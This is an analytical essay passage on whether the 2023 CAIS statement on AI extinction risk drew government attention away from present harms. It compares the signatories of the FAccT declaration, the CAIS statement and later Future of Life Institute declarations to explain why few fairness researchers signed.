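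The public may have paid too little attention to extinction for the warning to distract from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the statement. They work for campaign groups and a communications agency, and want the public to demand action on AI's risks, including extinction. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and those about extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until August 2025, more than two years after the statement, when newspaper reports of a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots, led people to look for it.

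### Bletchley Park and the executive order

None of this evidence covers what officials did. One letter from famous scientists can lead a prime minister to change a government's plans, even if few people search for the subject. About a week after Rishi Sunak shared the CAIS statement, his government announced an international summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park that November.

Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction or catastrophe. The fourth combined democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individual experts had written to Sunak beforehand, calling the summit a missed opportunity. They said it marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI and focused on remote risks when algorithms were already getting people fired or unfairly profiling them for loans.

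The government answered that its choice of subject was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", which it thought other international processes and each country's own laws could handle better. This argument has some merit, since international summits tend to leave local problems, such as litter, to each country. But bias in AI isn't local in that way, because companies sell the same products in many countries. Leaving the wider risks to other processes also works only if those processes get comparable effort, which the summit's organizers could not promise.

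The House of Lords later called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The nearer dangers the Lords listed were mostly security threats, including cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The same article argues that neither side of the debate adequately describes AI's harms to the global South, so a government could avoid being distracted by extinction risk and still overlook most of the people affected.

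The evidence from Washington favors the signers. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League had been among the critics, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference.

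Counting the subjects an order mentions can mislead, though, because it can mention every present harm and still place most of its strongest requirements elsewhere. One of this order's firmest requirements was that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, while much of its text on discrimination asked agencies for guidance and reports. The bills are even weaker evidence, since members of Congress can introduce a bill without expecting a vote.

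President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both bias and dangerous models. The following month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute was clearly setting aside a present harm, but it was turning toward crime, cyberattacks and weapons at a time when the US government had become hostile to work on bias, so the change is hard to attribute to the 2023 statement on extinction.

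### The "visibility gap"

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case that the warning drew governments' attention away from present harms, in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI research, and they presented the paper at FAccT. Foundation models are large systems like GPT-4 that companies adapt to many uses. The researchers describe a "visibility gap" between the documented consequences of these models and the speculative risks that dominate discussion among governments. They blame high-profile warnings in 2023, "most notably" the CAIS statement, for a focus on speculative risks that reached the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries discussed rules for advanced AI.

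To show what governments were missing, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on the harms and risks of foundation models, nearly all published between 2018 and mid-2023. They sorted the harms into 14 categories and three levels: individuals, society and the biosphere. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination, and fewer were about overdependence on AI or the difficulty of leaving a system once people rely on it.

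The review gives good evidence that researchers had documented a great many harms that governments could have acted on in 2023. Its evidence about what governments attended to is weaker, because it relies on a reading of a few prominent initiatives and does not count agenda items or compare them with earlier years. Governments had often ignored research on algorithmic harm before May 2023 too, as Tawana Petty and others had complained, so a gap between research and government attention after the statement could have continued from before it.

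The gap also varies by setting. It is plain at Bletchley Park but hard to find in Biden's order. The critics' case is strongest for international initiatives, which Domínguez Hernández and colleagues wrote about, and weakest for American lawmaking, from which Swoboda and colleagues drew most of their examples.

### Hearings, budgets and a missing comparison

Three years after the statement, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, weighed Hoes and Gilardi's experiments against the visibility gap and still treated the effects on agendas, funding and regulators as open questions. These effects are hard to judge partly because "distraction" can mean that present harms get a smaller share of attention or that they get less attention in total. Suppose a legislature held ten hearings on AI in the year before the warning, all on present harms,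 and 30 in the year after, 18 of them on present harms. The share on present harms fell from 100% to 60%, but the number nearly doubled. A critic could cite the fall in share and a signer the rise in number, but neither would know how many hearings on present harms there would have been without the warning.

A useful study would need a comparison group. Researchers could collect hearings, bills, staff assignments and research budgets from many legislatures and regulators, covering the two years before and the two years after May 2023, and have people who do not know the dates sort each item by the harm it addresses. They could then compare bodies that took evidence from the statement's signers with similar bodies that did not. If time spent on present harms rose from 40 to 50 hours a month in the first group and from 40 to 60 in the second, the warning would have drawn about ten hours a month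 away from present harms, even though neither group spent less time on them than before.

Such a comparison could still mislead, because officials who invited the signers may already have been losing interest in bias. Researchers could avoid that problem with an experiment in which several hundred legislative aides fill the same ten hearing slots, and a randomly chosen half read the CAIS statement first. Unlike the people who rated headlines for Hoes and Gilardi, the aides would have to take a slot from one subject to give it to another. The slots would be imaginary, though, and aides might be more careful with real ones.

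## Why few ethics scholars signed

A few weeks after the CAIS statement, FAccT published its own declaration and invited people to sign it. Comparing the two lists of signatories shows roughly how many fairness and accountability researchers also signed the extinction warning.

About 280 people signed the declaration, besides FAccT's five-member executive committee. Eight of them also appear on the list of extinction statement signatories that the Center for AI Safety displayed on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's launch, and two more appear on its later list. An eleventh, Alan Chan, wrote with Brauner in Time that they had both signed the statement.

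| Name | Affiliation on the FAccT list | Evidence of signing the CAIS statement |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon and Oxford | Launch list |
| Andrew Critch | Encultured AI and UC Berkeley | Launch list |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Launch list |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute | Launch list |
| Zachary Kenton | Google DeepMind | Launch list |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Launch list |
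| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Cambridge | Launch list |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Louisville | Launch list |
| Brian Christian | UC Berkeley and Oxford | Later list |
| Nicolas Moës | The Future Society | Later list |
| Alan Chan | Mila, University of Montreal | His article in Time |

Eleven out of 280 is about 4%. None of the five committee members (Carlos Castillo, Alexandra Chouldechova, Maria De-Arteaga, Michael Ekstrand and Seth Lazar) appears on the launch list or the later one.

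The true overlap may be larger. Some names have different spellings across the lists, and a few people gave FAccT only a first name. Both versions of the CAIS list also end in a "Show More" button, and the archived launch page does not show the names behind it. Chan and Jan Brauner helped collect the signatures but are missing from the visible part of both versions.

A missing name is also poor evidence of what somebody thinks. Haydn Belfield signed the FAccT declaration as a member of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, yet his name isn't on the visible part of the CAIS list. Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell, Alex Hanna and Rumman Chowdhury all plainly care about present harms, but none of them is on the FAccT list.

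### Safety researchers on the FAccT list

Most of the eleven seem to have come from the side concerned with extinction risk. Krueger, Critch, Yampolskiy, Kenton and Ó hÉigeartaigh are better known for work on AI safety or the long-term risks of AI than for studying discrimination. Kasirzadeh most clearly works on both, and Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* covers biased software as well as future systems. This is a judgment about careers, and others might sort the names differently. But if it is roughly right, fewer than eleven fairness researchers signed the CAIS statement.

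The wording of the two texts probably explains some of this. Someone who feared extinction could sign FAccT's mild declaration without conceding anything, but a fairness researcher who signed the CAIS statement had to accept that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Philosophers and responsible-AI executives

The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that the signers included "ethicists". This is true in the ordinary sense of the word, which covers moral philosophers, and several of them signed. About 20 people on the launch list have "philosophy" in their job titles, including Peter Railton, who works on moral philosophy. William MacAskill and Toby Ord signed too, and the later list adds Peter Singer and Hilary Greaves.

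Some signers also worked on the social effects of technology. Marian Croak ran Google's center for responsible AI, Helen King was a senior director of responsibility at Google DeepMind, and Marina Jirotka was a professor of human-centered computing at Oxford. The later list also includes Thryn Shapira, the AI ethics lead for Google Photos, and Nell Watson, who worked on AI ethics for the IEEE Standards Association.

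The scarcity of signatures is specific to fairness and accountability research. A philosopher who studies obligations to future generations, or how to act under uncertainty, already works on questions that the case for the statement depends on, while someone who audits hiring software usually doesn't. This difference in training may have mattered as much as any difference in values, though the lists can't show that.

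### Whom did CAIS ask?

The lists of signers don't show who was invited. If CAIS invited all 280 FAccT signers, about 96% refused or ignored the invitation. If it invited only 22, including the eleven who signed, half accepted. The lists fit both cases equally well.

Recruitment seems to have followed personal and professional networks. Eleven people on the launch list worked at the University of Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor, compared with eight from the whole FAccT list. Nine physicists and astronomers appear in a row, perhaps because one of them asked the others to sign, or only because CAIS grouped them for display.

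The FAccT list also has clusters, with nine signers who listed the University of Michigan as their affiliation and seven who listed Data & Society. The CAIS launch list includes nobody from Data & Society and two Michigan professors, neither of whom signed the FAccT declaration. Open letters usually spread through colleagues, so two fields that seldom work together would produce mostly separate lists even if their members agreed.

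CAIS also had a reason to seek signatures from other kinds of experts. It wanted to show that experts feared the technology, and the people who had built it were the most persuasive. In its press release, CAIS highlighted Turing Award winners, writers of standard textbooks, highly cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. A scholar of biased welfare software fits none of these groups, and inviting one would have done little to support the statement's comparison with nuclear war. This motive is inferred from the signatories CAIS highlighted, and the organizers may have invited many fairness researchers but persuaded few to sign.

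Many FAccT signers would not have fit the categories on the CAIS list. CAIS sorted its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and nearly all the signers at launch were professors, company researchers, executives or heads of organizations. The FAccT signers included artists, an illustrator and people who gave no affiliation. A fairer percentage would exclude them and be somewhat higher than 4%.

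Recruitment can't be the whole explanation, because anyone could ask to sign through a form on the CAIS website. Fairness researchers knew about the statement within days, since it was widely reported and their colleagues were arguing about it. Yet only two more FAccT signers appear on the visible part of the later, much longer list. CAIS also had at least one contact among the people it supposedly missed, because Chan, who helped recruit signers, also signed the FAccT declaration. Still, few people look for a letter to sign after it has made headlines, and anyone who added a name in June 2023 would have been taking a side in a public quarrel.

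### Disagreement with the sentence

Disagreement is the best-documented explanation, since several scholars who did not sign published their reasons. Timnit Gebru, Arvind Narayanan, Tawana Petty, Jenna Burrell, Deborah Raji and Sarah Myers West all signed the FAccT declaration and criticized the warning or the attention that extinction was getting. Lazar, who sat on the committee, published his objection on the day of the launch. Disagreement is enough to explain why these seven did not sign, without a theory about networks.

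The seven critics are a small and unusually outspoken group, however. Besides them and the eleven people who signed both texts, more than 260 people signed the FAccT declaration, which does not record their views on extinction. Some probably agreed with Gebru that the danger was imaginary, and others with Lazar that it was real but not urgent. Others may have had no opinion. Some readers of the CAIS list wrongly assumed that every signer shared the fears of the most famous ones, and treating the critics as spokespeople for all 280 FAccT signers would repeat that mistake.

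When Alondra Nelson shared the FAccT declaration on Twitter, she quoted a policy group at the Institute for Advanced Study, where she was a professor. The group held that neglected present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both "warrant urgent attention", VentureBeat reported. Dan Hendrycks had been defending the CAIS statement with a similar argument, but Nelson is not on its list of signatories. She may have objected to the word "extinction", or to ranking the risk beside nuclear war, or CAIS may never have asked her.

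### Signing beside Sam Altman

A fairness researcher who fully agreed with the statement might still have refused to join a list whose top names included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Much of the field's work is holding such companies responsible for their products, and signing would have lent the researcher's credibility to people they wanted governments to restrain. Amnesty International, which complained of a "brutal double irony", also objected mostly to who had signed.

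This can't be an objection to the industry as a whole, because the FAccT list includes employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Salesforce. Presumably ethics scholars are more willing to be listed with a colleague who audits a company's products from inside than with the person who decides to release them.

The earlier pause letter made specific demands, and the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it, but four of the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" still rejected it. It is an imperfect comparison, because Elon Musk had signed the letter and it contained the talk of powerful digital minds that they disliked most. But it suggests that removing the chief executives from the CAIS list would not have been enough to persuade these four to sign.

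### Google, Gebru and Mitchell

The last explanation is distrust, which goes back to the end of 2020. At the time, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so and wrote that if they weren't met, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her. In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell and put Marian Croak in charge of a new center for responsible AI that took over the team.

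Croak is therefore an awkward example of the ethics field's support for the statement. She held one of the most senior responsible-AI jobs in the industry, but many of Gebru's supporters would have seen her as the company's replacement leadership. Her signature is evidence that an executive responsible for AI ethics took extinction risk seriously, but it would have done little to reassure people who had protested Gebru's departure.

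Petty had this history in mind when she said on Democracy Now! that the companies were to blame for the lack of cooperation between the two groups. In this view, less than three years after a woman lost her job over a paper on the dangers of large language models, newspapers around the world reported the fears of men who had built them.

Distrust of the executives who signed would understandably make others reluctant to sign, but it is hard to show how many people it affected. Gebru, Mitchell and Bender also rejected the content of the statement, which is enough to explain why they refused. Distrust would matter most among people who half agreed with the statement, and they had the least reason to write an article about it. Their own accounts would be better evidence than the lists of signatories. Researchers could survey the FAccT signers, asking whether CAIS had invited them, then showing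 half of them the statement with the executives' names and the other half the statement alone. If 10% of those who saw the names and 30% of those who didn't were willing to sign, the names would have put off about one in five.

### The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

Two later documents had different signatories and different demands, so they provide a partial test of why few ethics scholars signed the CAIS statement. The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It is nearly as short as the CAIS sentence, but it calls for prohibiting companies from developing superintelligence.

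More than 50,000 people signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and described the text as building on the Center's 2023 statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI, but no head of a leading AI company. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, thought that AI could help advance human rights and reduce inequality, but that pursuing superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity".

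Hardin names none of the best-known fairness researchers. This is weak evidence that they didn't sign, because the Future of Life Institute wrote the release to attract journalists and would naturally mention Prince Harry before a professor who studies hiring software. The names do show whom the organizers thought worth publicizing, which was mostly computer scientists in 2023 and also clergy, soldiers and actors by 2025.

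### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The second document is a better test because its demands cover many of the critics' subjects. The Future of Life Institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, after a meeting in New Orleans. The organizers deliberately left out industry figures such as Altman and Musk and invited unions, civil-society organizations and religious groups, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

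One of the declaration's 33 principles repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Others would make developers legally liable for defects, give people power over their personal data, prevent AI monopolies, and stop companies from gaining undue influence over the rules that govern them. Gebru and Myers West had asked for some of the same things.

This list was longer than the one Hendrycks had avoided in 2023, but it still won support from a wide range of groups. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, names faith groups, conservative media voices, labor unions and progressive advocacy groups as supporters. Evidently a long list can also attract people if each group finds something on it that it badly wants. Some accepted the rest with reservations. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the text but noted that its provisions on liability and competition would need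 "elaboration".

The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed the declaration. So did Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and Common Cause, which campaigns on democracy and elections. The CAIS statement took signatures only from individuals, so these groups could not have signed it as organizations, but nobody on its launch list named a union as their employer either.

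Individual critics also endorsed the declaration. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize protests at Google before leaving in 2019 and had wanted labor organizing and privacy law to deal with AI's main threats, signed alongside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Michael Kleinman, who co-wrote Amnesty's response to the CAIS statement, signed as a member of the Future of Life Institute. Whittaker's distrust of technology companies didn't stop her from signing a text with people who fear extinction. But she may have signed mainly for the principles on privacy and monopoly, much as Bruce Schneier had signed the CAIS statement without believing that AI posed an extinction risk.

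Only five of the 280 FAccT signers are on the declaration's list: Krueger, Hadfield-Menell, Yampolskiy, David Manheim and the futurist Gerd Leonhard. (A possible sixth, Michael Huang, gave FAccT no affiliation and may or may not be the PauseAI organizer of that name.) The first three had also signed the CAIS statement. The share of FAccT signers who signed fell from about 4% for the CAIS statement to about 2% for the declaration, even though the chief executives were no longer among the signers and the demands were explicit. DAIR, the AI Now Institute, Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and the American Civil Liberties Union are missing from the list of organizations.

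The two counts were taken three years apart, and many of the 280 may never have heard of the second document. But anyone could endorse it through its website, and travel agents, students and a 12-year-old boy did. If Altman's presence and the vague text had been the main reasons not to sign in 2023, more fairness researchers should have signed in 2026.

Ethics scholars might also have stayed away because the text leaves out their field's central subject. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, bias, police use of AI or the people who label training data. The principle on liberty protects speech, religious practice and association. A rights group could notice this omission even if it supported nearly all of the principles.

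The declaration's individual endorsers also include Steve Bannon, who was chief strategist to President Trump, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Some civil rights advocates would probably find it harder to sign beside Bannon than beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If that guess is right, the declaration removed one possible objection and added another. A cleaner test would need a text calling for protection from discrimination as well as from superintelligence, and a list of signers with neither Altman nor Bannon near the top.
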